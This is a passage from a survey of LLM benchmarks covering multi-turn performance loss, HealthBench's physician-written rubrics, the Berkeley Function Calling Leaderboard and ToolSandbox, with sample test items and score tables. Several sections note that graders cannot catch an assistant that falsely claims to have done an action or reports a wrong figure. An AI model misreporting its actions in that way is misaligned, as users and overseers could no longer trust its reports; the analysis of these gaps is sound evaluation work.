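The main experiment used the full, joined and split conditions, with 600 instructions, 15 models and ten runs of each combination, for more than 200,000 conversations. It added two tasks, captioning tables and summarising documents. Scores fell by an average of 39% between the full and split conditions, and every model did worse on every task. The percentage is relative to the full score, so GPT-4.1's drop from 94.7 to 62.9 on tool calls is a fall of 34%. Models in the joined condition kept 95% of their full score, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss. The same models can solve the same problems when the pieces arrive together, which suggests that the loss comes from poor monitoring of the conversation rather than poor reasoning. They answer before they have enough information and then fail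 to revise the answer properly.

By the last message of the recap condition, the model has seen the same list as in the joined condition and has had extra attempts. If the earlier conversation did no harm, GPT-4o should score at least 90.9, but it scores 76.6. Laban and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on their own earlier answers, neglect information from the middle of the conversation, and write long replies full of assumptions that they later confuse with what the user said. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had the same trouble. Telling the model in advance that the user would probably reveal the request gradually improved scores by only about 1%.

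Several turns alone aren't enough to cause the problem. In a small additional test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither did noticeably worse than when it arrived whole. New sentences don't change the translation of the old ones, whereas a new fact about melting changes the entire answer. Most MT-Bench follow-ups are closer to the translation task, which is one reason good scores on them revealed so little.

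### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. For each instruction, they take the ten scores $S$ from the repeated runs and compute

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude, $A$, is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability, $U$, is the gap between a good run and a bad run of the same instruction. From the full condition to the split condition, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Unreliability averaged about 50 points in the split condition.

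Splitting an instruction can make a model fail much more often without lowering its aptitude score. In four of the six tasks, an answer is either right or wrong, so each run scores 0 or 100. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten single-turn runs but in only three of ten split ones. Its aptitude is 100 both times, because its good runs still succeed, and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The whole drop in successes is therefore counted as unreliability. The unchanged aptitude shows that the model can still solve the problem in conversation, which matters to a developer looking for a remedy, but a customer who has one conversation would care about the average score.

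Setting the randomness of GPT-4o's output to its lowest level cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with full instructions, but unreliability stayed around 30 with split ones. With split instructions, a small difference in an early reply can affect all the later ones.

### Results from 2026

The effect is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on recent models. The drop was 33%, compared with 39% in the earlier test, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python tasks.

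Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the test on five models and published the results in September. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points on a 100-point scale, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. These are absolute losses, so they can't be compared directly with the 39% and 33%. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, roughly 9 more than in this study, which used different settings. A smaller loss in a new study is therefore not in itself evidence of a better model. But Luna lost less than GPT-4o under identical conditions, which suggests some real progress. The study did not include the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

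Li and colleagues also tested how much the model's own earlier replies contribute to the loss. They replayed 2,973 of the conversations with every assistant reply except the last replaced by "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, a small part of the loss, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Scores for tool calls rose by 22 points, while scores for Python functions fell by 13, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful drafts. Deleting all of a model's earlier replies is therefore a poor general remedy, even though some of them clearly do damage.

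Two other papers treat the problem as easier to fix than the original study did. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a mismatch between what users mean and what the model understands, rather than a lack of capability. Using a second model to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions reduced the loss significantly. This explanation is partly consistent with the original study, which also found that models could often solve the problems on a good run. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models, using their own single-turn answers as the guide, and concluded that the gap is "largely closeable". The training also taught them to hold back mid-conversation. The paper acknowledges that about 100 test instructions per task is a small basis for that conclusion.

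It is also unclear how often real conversations look like this. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, call the split-instruction set-up narrow. In the real chat logs they studied, 36.4% of user messages after the first were self-contained, and people often changed the subject. Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, but they expect real losses to be larger, because real users misunderstand things, give up, and sometimes never supply the missing fact. Since both points can be true, the experiment is a poor guide to how much an average user loses, though it gives a reasonable idea of how badly models handle a gradually revealed request.

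Huang and colleagues did find the same underlying weakness in the real logs. In one conversation, a user who had received code for one method of plotting data asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the old code, which caused a bug in the new code. When the researchers removed the model's previous reply, it wrote the code correctly.

### Answers without consequences

None of these tests checks whether an assistant has carried out an action in the world. MultiChallenge's judge sees only the text of the last reply, so an assistant could falsely claim to have ordered the nut-free dessert without losing marks. The split-instruction graders run the Python functions and the database queries, but the queries only retrieve data. Tool calls are compared with a reference and not executed. In one task, the user asks for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon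 5, and the grader checks only the calls the model wrote.

The split-instruction test exposes models' habit of guessing too early, but a model that does this and later corrects itself still gets full marks because the best attempt counts. If each attempt issued a refund or changed a booking, the early guess would already have taken effect. The test also gives no credit for asking a good question, since the simulated user keeps revealing pieces of the instruction anyway. ToolSandbox and ToolTurns examine whether an agent asks for missing information before it makes a tool call.

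## Health conversations graded by physicians' criteria: HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, grades each reply on a list of weighted criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, rather than on a single yes-or-no question as MultiChallenge does. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. As in MultiChallenge, the conversation is fixed and the model writes only the next reply.

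### Conversations and criteria

According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, language models generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail. The users are members of the public or health professionals, and OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. The counts come from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in the UK AI Security Institute's open collection.

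| Theme | Conversations | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Adapt to local resources and kinds of care |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Handle ambiguous symptoms and unsettled evidence |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Match the user's level of knowledge |
| Context seeking | 594 | Notice missing information and ask for it |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Recognise an emergency and direct the user to care |
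| Health data tasks | 477 | Write or process clinical documents |
| Response depth | 360 | Give the right amount of detail |

Context seeking and responding under uncertainty test monitoring, because the model has to notice what it doesn't know. The criteria are also labelled by the quality they assess, with 39% for completeness, 33% for accuracy, 16% for awareness of context, 8% for communication and 4% for following instructions.

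### From criteria to a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, reads the conversation and the reply and decides separately whether the reply meets each criterion. If criterion $i$ is worth $p_i$ points, and $m_i$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, p_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i > 0} p_i}$$

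The denominator is the most points a reply could earn. A single reply can score below zero, but the average over all conversations cannot.

The following example is invented, including the criteria and the points. A 60-year-old man who mentioned earlier that he has high blood pressure writes that his chest has felt tight since dinner and that he is sweating. He asks which antacid to take. Reply A tells him in plain words to call an ambulance because this could be a heart attack. Reply B is more thorough but suggests seeing a doctor tomorrow.

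| Invented criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| Explains that these symptoms can mean a heart attack | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Admits that it cannot rule out heartburn from a message | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Asks whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Advises taking an antacid and waiting | −9 | 0 | 0 |
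| **Total out of 28** | | **20 (0.71)** | **18 (0.64)** |

Reply B could lead to the man's death, yet it scores only slightly lower than Reply A. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, since points for one quality can make up for the lack of another. ClinConsensus uses a threshold instead. The ranking also depends on the weights. If calling an ambulance were worth 7 points, Reply B would win by 0.72 to 0.68. *GAPS* (2025), which presents another rival benchmark, objects that people set HealthBench's weights by hand without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another.

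*GAPS* also criticizes the criteria for having no formal link to medical evidence. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) later compared the 1,135 criteria of a successor, HealthBench Professional, with authoritative guidelines, using a language model and some manual verification. It set aside 150 criteria on non-medical matters such as formatting. The guidelines supported most of the rest (881 of 985) and contradicted 28. This is good evidence for the content of those criteria, but it doesn't justify the points attached to them.

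A list of criteria can also miss errors that its writers did not anticipate. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether criteria could distinguish original answers from versions containing hallucinations (false statements made up by a model). On HealthBench, the two versions tied less often when a conversation had more criteria. But the benefit levelled off, because an extra criterion helps only if it relates to the false statement.

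### Agreement with physicians

To check the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician judgments on whether particular replies met particular criteria. The usual measure of agreement is macro F1. F1 combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that physicians confirm with the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge matches. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge gains little by marking every criterion as met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as the judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme.

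GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, which is not very well. Two physicians gave the same verdict in 77.5% of cases, but because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, two verdicts given at random at that rate would match about 65% of the time. A judge that passed every reply would get a macro F1 of about 0.44.

Physicians disagreed most often on context seeking (30.0% of cases) and emergency referrals (25.8%), which are among the behaviours that matter most for safety. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. Where the medical evidence itself was uncertain, they disagreed on only 13.4%, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Physicians seem to find it harder to agree on how to handle an incomplete question than one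 that medicine hasn't settled. But the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and 94% of cases had just two graders, so there was usually no majority to settle a disagreement.

The judgments also cover only 34 criteria, each of which applies to many conversations, so they don't show how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation. GPT-4.1 may have the usual biases of LLM judges, and it comes from the same company as many of the models it grades.

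### Launch scores and the effect of the judge

When HealthBench launched, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52%, GPT-4o 32% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 16%. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13%. Physicians who could use replies from OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 48%, about the same as the 49% those models scored alone. The 13% is weak evidence that doctors give bad advice, because completeness is the largest group of criteria and a busy doctor who writes three correct sentences will miss many of them.

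OpenAI also published two smaller sets. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations, on which o3 scored 32%. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only the 34 shared criteria, which cover critical behaviours that physicians agreed on. In February 2026, Inspect Evals reran three models on 250 conversations from each set, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Model | Full set: launch, rerun | Hard: launch, rerun | Consensus errors: launch, rerun |
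|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52%, 46.6% | 19%, 24.3% | 8%, 19.4% |
| o1 | 42%, 39.8% | 8%, 18.0% | 8%, 20.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35%, 38.7% | 2%, 20.5% | 12%, 21.8% |

The standard errors are about 2 points, so chance does not explain the larger differences. The Gemini version also changed, but the most likely cause is the judge, which appears to have graded Hard more leniently and Consensus more strictly. A HealthBench score is hard to interpret unless the report names the judge.

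### The worst of several answers

An average can hide an occasional dangerous reply. HealthBench therefore also has a measure called worst-at-$k$, for which the model answers each conversation several times and only the lowest of $k$ scores counts. For $M$ conversations,

$$\text{worst-at-}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \min(s_{j,1}, \ldots, s_{j,k})$$

where the $s_{j,\cdot}$ are the scores of $k$ randomly chosen answers to conversation $j$. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to ten answers for each of 60 cases. Suppose nine of a model's ten answers score 0.8 and one scores 0. The average is 0.72. A random choice of five answers includes the bad one half the time, so worst-at-5 is 0.40, and worst-at-10 is 0. If answers could only pass or fail, this would be the same as pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ attempts succeed.

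*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than the average, so a model that averages 60% would score 40% at worst. Some of the drop may come from mistakes by the judge, because the lowest of many scores is the most likely to contain one.

### Scores and revisions in 2026

Scores on the original benchmark have barely moved. The *HealthBench* page on the site LLM Reference lists OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models at 55.8% to 57.0% in June 2026, and at 32.0% to 33.1% on HealthBench Hard. These scores include a correction for length, since a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Because GPT-5.6 Terra's answers were longer than GPT-5.6 Luna's, the correction reduced Terra's lead on Hard from 2.9 percentage points (34.3% to 31.4%) to 0.7 (32.7% to 32.0%).

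Even without correction, the leading GPT-5.6 model scored 55.6% on the full set, lower than o3 a year earlier, possibly because its answers averaged only 1,764 characters. The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, a podcast interview with OpenAI's Karan Singhal, gives the best score on HealthBench Hard as 40%, up from 0% for GPT-4o. Because the methods behind these scores differ in so many ways, they are a poor guide to how much models have improved since 2025.

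In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 60.5%, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* page.

### The missing patient

In the invented example, Reply B earns three points for asking whether the pain spreads. The man never answers, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have changed its advice if he had said yes. It also doesn't show whether he would have called an ambulance after Reply A or decided the pain was only heartburn. The model has no tools, so it cannot check his records or book an appointment, and nobody observes what happens to his health.

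Other health benchmarks have the same gap. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) found that every reusable benchmark in its review tested a single turn, although one supplied an earlier conversation as context. OpenAI has begun to go further on mental health. Its October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes mental health tests with adversarial simulated users.

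### Results with real users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be involved and what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual source at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

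When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

The transcripts show two separate problems. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The second, larger problem was that users often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer, perhaps because the models offered 2.21 conditions on average and only 34% of them were right. HealthBench can partly test for the first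 problem by rewarding models that ask questions, but it cannot detect the second.

Bean and colleagues also found the kind of inconsistency that worst-at-$k$ is meant to detect. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The study compared its results with scores on 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, rather than with HealthBench. The MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients did better than real people and predicted their results poorly. HealthBench is closer to real use than MedQA, so it might predict people's results better, but that remains untested. The study is also limited because its participants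 were not ill and its models date from 2024.

A more recent study tested ChatGPT Health, a product OpenAI launched in January 2026, on written cases. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health failed to send users to an emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians thought required one. A published reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), objects that the test made the model choose one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. In the reply's own experiments, a more natural format raised accuracy by 6.4 points, a real but modest effect. The reply does not claim that natural conversation solves the problem.

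Evidence from actual patients is still limited. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every chat. None of the chats met the researchers' preset safety criteria for stopping, but the physicians made corrections or additions in up to six. Google's parent company paid for the study, which had no comparison group and so cannot show whether the chatbot did better or worse than ordinary history-taking. The Cognitive Revolution describes a randomised trial that OpenAI ran with Penda Health, a Kenyan healthcare provider, in which patients had significantly better outcomes if their doctors used AI. That trial measured patients' health, but it did not test what happens when patients use the model themselves.

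## Writing correct tool calls: the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

A model that books a medical appointment, rather than just recommending one as in HealthBench, has to write a correct tool call. The Gorilla project at the University of California, Berkeley, has run the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) since 2024. BFCL began as a test of this skill, and later versions added conversations, web search and memory.

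API-Bank and ToolAlpaca, both from 2023, had already tested whether a model could select an interface, fill in its arguments and produce a valid call. *TinyLLM* (2025) notes that API-Bank's evaluation was runnable. Running a call shows directly whether it works, but somebody has to build every tool. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, say the field still had no standard test because it is hard to decide when a call is valid and hard to collect varied functions from the real world.

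### Grading a parsed call

The model receives a user's request and one or more function definitions. A definition contains the function's name, a description, and the name, type and meaning of each argument. In an example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, the function is `calc_binomial_probability` and all three arguments are required:

| Argument | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| n | integer | How many trials there are |
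| k | integer | How many of them succeed |
| p | float (a decimal number) | The chance of success on one trial |

The user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants to know the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls.

BFCL's main grading method first parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which has separate branches for the function name and the arguments. Differences in spacing and in the order of named arguments therefore don't affect the grade. The call passes only if the function name is correct, all required arguments are present, and each value has the right type and is on a list of permitted values.

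| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `calc_binomial_probability(k=5, n=20, p=0.6)` | Pass | The order differs from the reference, but the name, types and values are right. |
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=6, p=0.6)` | Fail | Wrong value: six is the face of the die, and the user wants five successes. |
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p="60%")` | Fail | Wrong type: the definition requires a decimal number, and this is text. |

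*Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes some finer rules. For example, the order of items in a list matters, and if a request needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole case.

The die question comes from a part of BFCL that runs the call and compares the result with the correct one. Running a call and parsing it can produce different grades. For example, a model could count the rolls that are not sixes and call the function with k=15 and p=0.4. The result is still about 0.13%, so the call passes if the grader runs it. If the grader parses it instead, the call fails unless the designers listed those values as acceptable.

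Parsing doesn't require a working version of each function, so Patil and colleagues could extend the method to thousands of them. It is also exactly repeatable. *Notation Matters* (2026) called BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it used, because BFCL needs no LLM judge. However, the list of permitted values has to be complete. *Switchcraft* (2026), a Microsoft paper, gives the example of a sales-tax function for which "IL" and "Illinois" are equally good. It found BFCL's checker significantly biased on every other benchmark it tried, so the checker may not work on other researchers' data.

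### Single calls and irrelevant functions

The first version, online by March 2024, used requests and functions written by experts. These make up the "non-live" part of the current version. The sizes below are from *BFCL-v4*, in the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation library that includes the test.

| Category | Cases | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 550 | Call the one available function once (400 cases in Python, 100 in Java, 50 in JavaScript) |
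| Multiple | 200 | Pick the right function from several |
| Parallel | 200 | Call one function several times, such as once for each of three cities |
| Parallel multiple | 200 | Pick from several functions and make several calls |
| Irrelevance | 240 | Make no call, because no function fits |

In one irrelevance case, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only available function calculates body mass index from weight and height. A model that matches words rather than meaning may call it with the triangle's height. The correct response is to make no call. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the model can explain that no function applies or simply reply, so it would pass whether it gave the right area, gave a wrong one or apologised.

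A model that never called anything would score 100% on irrelevance, so that score means little without the scores for actual calls. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) shows this with a small model trained on either unfiltered or cleaned data. The unfiltered data cut the model's accuracy on non-live calls by 57 points but raised its irrelevance score by 7. With the cleaned data, the model did better than the original on multi-turn tasks (26.6% compared with 21.9%), but its irrelevance score on the expert-written cases fell from 88.8% to 75.0%. Training a small model to use tools seems to make it more likely to call irrelevant ones.

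In 2024, the leaderboard reported four figures, according to *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024): the match between parsed calls, the match between results of executed calls, the detection of irrelevant functions, and a weighted average of all the parts. The current version, as EvalScope lists it, no longer includes single calls that the software executes.

### Functions contributed by users

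Requests written by experts tend to be tidy. According to Gorilla's release notes, version 2 added a "live" part in August 2024, with functions and requests from companies and other users. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) describes this part as a test of how well a model handles ambiguous requests.

The live part has 2,251 cases. In 1,053 of them the model has to choose among several functions, in 884 no function fits, and only 16 test parallel calls. The Bielik report's score of 43.75% on live parallel calls therefore represents 7 successes out of 16, and one more would have added over 6 percentage points.

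The larger categories suggest that real requests are harder. The Bielik models scored 93.5% to 97.5% when choosing among functions in the expert-written set, and 69.7% to 77.2% on the live equivalent. Some of this gap may come from the answer key, since it is harder to list every acceptable value for an ambiguous request.

Another live category tests the reverse of irrelevance. The model passes if it makes some relevant call, even with wrong arguments. The category has only 16 cases, and BFCL leaves it out of the overall score.

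### Conversations that change a state

Version 3, from September 2024, added multi-turn tasks to test whether a model makes the right call after earlier calls have changed something, which neither of the first two versions could show. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), which examined the checker's code, counts 200 underlying conversations across eight simulated services, including a file system, a travel agency, a car's controls and a trading account. Together the services have 128 functions.

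For each user message, the designers wrote a list of reference calls. The software runs these on one copy of the services and the model's calls on another, and applies two checks to each turn:

- **State**: the public contents of every service must be the same in both copies.
- **Response**: every result that the reference calls returned must be among the results the model has received so far, in any order.

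The second check is needed for requests that change nothing. If the user asks for an account balance and the model looks up a share price instead, the state is still correct, but the balance is missing from the results. Extra lookups don't count against the model.

*Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) explains that a conversation passes only if every turn passes both checks. This rule is all-or-nothing, like joint goal accuracy.

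Each of the 200 conversations appears in four variants, for a total of 800 cases in the current version. (*LoopTool*, from 2025, gives version 3 a total of 4,951 cases, 1,000 of them multi-turn. That is 200 more than in the table by Acikgoz and colleagues.)

| Variant | What changes |
|---|---|
| Base | Nothing; the model has all it needs |
| Long context | The model has all it needs, but with far more material to read |
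| Missing function | A necessary function is unavailable for one turn and then appears |
| Missing parameter | The user leaves out a necessary value and gives it in the next message |

In the last two variants, the model should ask for what is missing, according to the official task definition, but *Asking Earns Nothing* points out that the score does not measure whether it does. Suppose the user says "close my ticket" without saying which one. This turn has no reference calls, so a model that asks for the number, one that replies with a joke and one that looks up the user's tickets are all scored the same. A model that guesses and closes the wrong ticket will probably fail, but only because the next state check detects the change. These turns therefore reward leaving the services unchanged, although *CAREFUL-Bench* describes them as rewarding a request for information.

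On ordinary turns, if the reference contains a call and the model asks the user a question instead of making any call, the whole case fails. The model can't recover by waiting for an answer, since the user's messages are fixed.

### Web search, memory and format

By 2025, Patil and colleagues could report that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, while memory, dynamic decision-making and long tasks remained difficult. Version 4, from the same year, shifted the test accordingly. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) gives the weights, from which the overall score is

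$$0.2\,W + 0.2\,R + 0.3\,M + 0.1\,L + 0.1\,N + 0.1\,I$$

where $W$ is the score for web search, $R$ for memory, $M$ for multi-turn tasks, $L$ for live calls, $N$ for non-live calls and $I$ for irrelevance. Single-turn cases make up 3,641 of the 5,106 in EvalScope's count but only 30% of the score. A tester who leaves out web search cannot get more than 80%, because, as Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* explains, the software counts skipped categories as zero.

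The web-search part has 100 questions that each need several searches. One asks how many games an American football team won in 2024, and identifies the team only as the one from the birthplace of that year's Super Bowl halftime performer. The model has to find the performer, the birthplace, the team and then its record. Each question appears twice, the second time without the text excerpts that search engines show under each link, so the model has to open the pages. The searches use a live search service, so the test can change as the web changes.

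The memory part has 155 questions, which are run with three kinds of storage: facts filed under labels, a store searched by similarity of meaning, and a running summary. Unlike in LongMemEval, the model has to use tools to save and retrieve information. A failure could therefore come from a bad decision about what to save or from a badly written call.

Format sensitivity concerns whether a model still writes correct calls when the prompt's layout or the required notation changes. Neither the formula nor EvalScope's list of 22 categories includes it, so it does not affect the overall score. It still matters when comparing models, because some have a built-in interface for tool calls and others write them as ordinary text. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) had to match models with suitable parsing software before running BFCL.

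BFCL Audio is a spoken version of the benchmark. Salesforce warns that speech-recognition errors that are acceptable in a transcript can be catastrophic in a function call. One misheard letter in a customer's email address makes the argument wrong.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Willison noted in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* (March 2024) that the only non-proprietary model in the top ten was Gorilla's own. Gorilla's team also wrote the test, which is a reason for some caution about that result. The leading models have since improved so much on single calls that their scores on this part barely differ. *Agent-Reflex* (October 2026) observes that a model can score close to the maximum on non-live calls and still fail the multi-turn categories.

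As of March 2026, the leaderboard's multi-turn scores ranged widely even among strong models. GLM-4.6, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 68.00%, Gemini 3 Pro 63.12%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.37%, DeepSeek V3.2 44.88% and GPT-5.2 only 28.12%. This is a selection rather than a full ranking, and all five models now have successors. It would be surprising if GPT-5.2 were really so much worse at using tools than the other four, and there is good evidence that the benchmark partly explains its low score.

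Memorisation, by contrast, could inflate scores. *Switchcraft* warns that all but one of the benchmarks it used predate the training cutoff of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, so those models may have seen the answers.

### Errors in the reference answers

Gorilla has corrected the benchmark repeatedly. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.0)* (2024) includes a better comparison of decimal numbers, and later notes list fixes to the permitted answers in version 2 and to the simulated services in version 3. In *EigenData*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) audited the 200 base conversations and still found errors in 143 of them, and some of these had more than one kind of error.

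| Source of the error | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function definition | 39 | The definition requires a ticket's ID to be an integer, but the stored ID is the text "ticket_001". A model that follows the definition cannot close the ticket. |
| Function code | 91 | Setting a car's headlights to "auto", which the definition permits, turns them off. |
| Reference calls or grading | 82 | The reference posts the contents of a file with its phrases in sorted order. The sorting function only sorts lines, and the file has just one. |

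An error in a conversation does not always produce a wrong verdict. The headlight bug, for instance, affects only models that choose "auto" instead of "on". Chen and colleagues work for Eigen AI, whose software found and repaired the errors, so they had an interest in finding many. But their worked examples are convincing, and anyone can check them against the code.

A second audit measured wrong verdicts directly. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026, a separate paper from Koren and colleagues' but also called *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*) had three experts review 200 BFCL attempts by the model MiniMax-M2.7. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 40 cases (20%). Some attempts had failed over punctuation or differences in state unrelated to the request. *Forethought* (2026) describes what appears to be the same review, with the same number of annotators and hours, and does not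 claim that the annotators were independent of the team developing its own system. The 20% rate is for one model and could be quite different for another.

Chen and colleagues compared the leaderboard with a stricter automatic score on their repaired version and with human judgments:

| Model | Leaderboard, multi-turn | Repaired version | Passed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 68.00% | 32.5% | 54.8% |
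| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.12% | 42.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.37% | 38.0% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44.88% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.12% | 32.5% | 65.0% |

GPT-5.2 rises from last place to third when people do the grading, and GLM-4.6 falls from first to fourth. The comparison is loose because the annotators wrote new tasks for it, about 40 per model. With so few tasks, the margin of error is around 15 points, so the order of Claude and GPT-5.2 is uncertain. Leaderboard errors that mark correct answers wrong can't explain why GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek did worse with human graders. The new tasks may have been harder, which would make GPT-5.2's 37-point gain even more striking. The leaderboard probably understated GPT-5.2's ability by a wide margin. A habit of asking before acting could be part of the reason, though Chen and colleagues did not test for it.

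### What a correct call leaves open

Because BFCL's user cannot reply to the agent, the test penalises some behaviour that an operator would want. *CAREFUL-Bench* classifies 342 of the 1,142 reference calls in the base conversations as destructive. A model that asks "Are you sure?" before making one of these calls fails the case. The airline in the earlier example required an explicit yes before its agent charged a fee, so an agent trained to do well on BFCL might learn to break that rule. ToolSandbox and ToolTurns let a simulated user answer questions, and τ-bench adds a written policy that the agent must follow. BFCL has no such policy, so in none of its cases does the user request something they are not entitled to.

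The multi-turn checks also don't cover what the agent tells the user, so an agent that looks up the right account balance but reports a different one can still pass.

The test also doesn't cover whether the request was a good idea. For example, a traveller might ask an agent to cancel a non-refundable flight because he needs the money back. A call with the right booking number would cancel the flight as requested, but he would lose both the seat and the fare.

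## Asking for missing information: ToolSandbox and ToolTurns

Unlike BFCL, ToolSandbox (2024) and ToolTurns (2026) have a simulated user who can answer the agent's questions. This lets designers test whether an agent notices that it lacks something, such as the name of a message's recipient. The agent may also lack a phone connection or a tool, and some questions have no answer.

### Hidden dependencies in ToolSandbox

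*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated phone assistant built at Apple. It has 34 tools for messages, reminders, maps and similar jobs, and 1,032 test scenarios. About 44% of the tools are stateful, meaning they read, change or depend on stored facts about the phone. For example, sending a message requires cellular service and looking up a share price requires wifi. The phone can't turn on either connection in low battery mode.

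These dependencies are hidden in the sense that the user never mentions them, and the agent usually discovers them when a call fails. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a message while the phone's cellular service is off. A successful attempt might go like this:

1. The agent asks who the message is for and what it should contain.
2. It searches the contacts for the phone number.
3. It tries to send the message and gets a connection error.
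4. It turns on cellular service. If low battery mode blocks this, it has to turn that off first and then come back to this step.
5. It sends the message again.

ToolSandbox has 224 scenarios in which the user starts with an incomplete request, 192 in which the task depends on the phone's state, and 224 in which the designers removed a tool that the agent needs. These categories can overlap. GPT-4o plays the user and makes a mistake in about 8% of conversations.

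### Milestones and minefields

An agent can look up the phone number before or after it turns on the service, so a fixed sequence of calls would be a poor answer key. ToolSandbox instead uses milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. The message example has four milestones:

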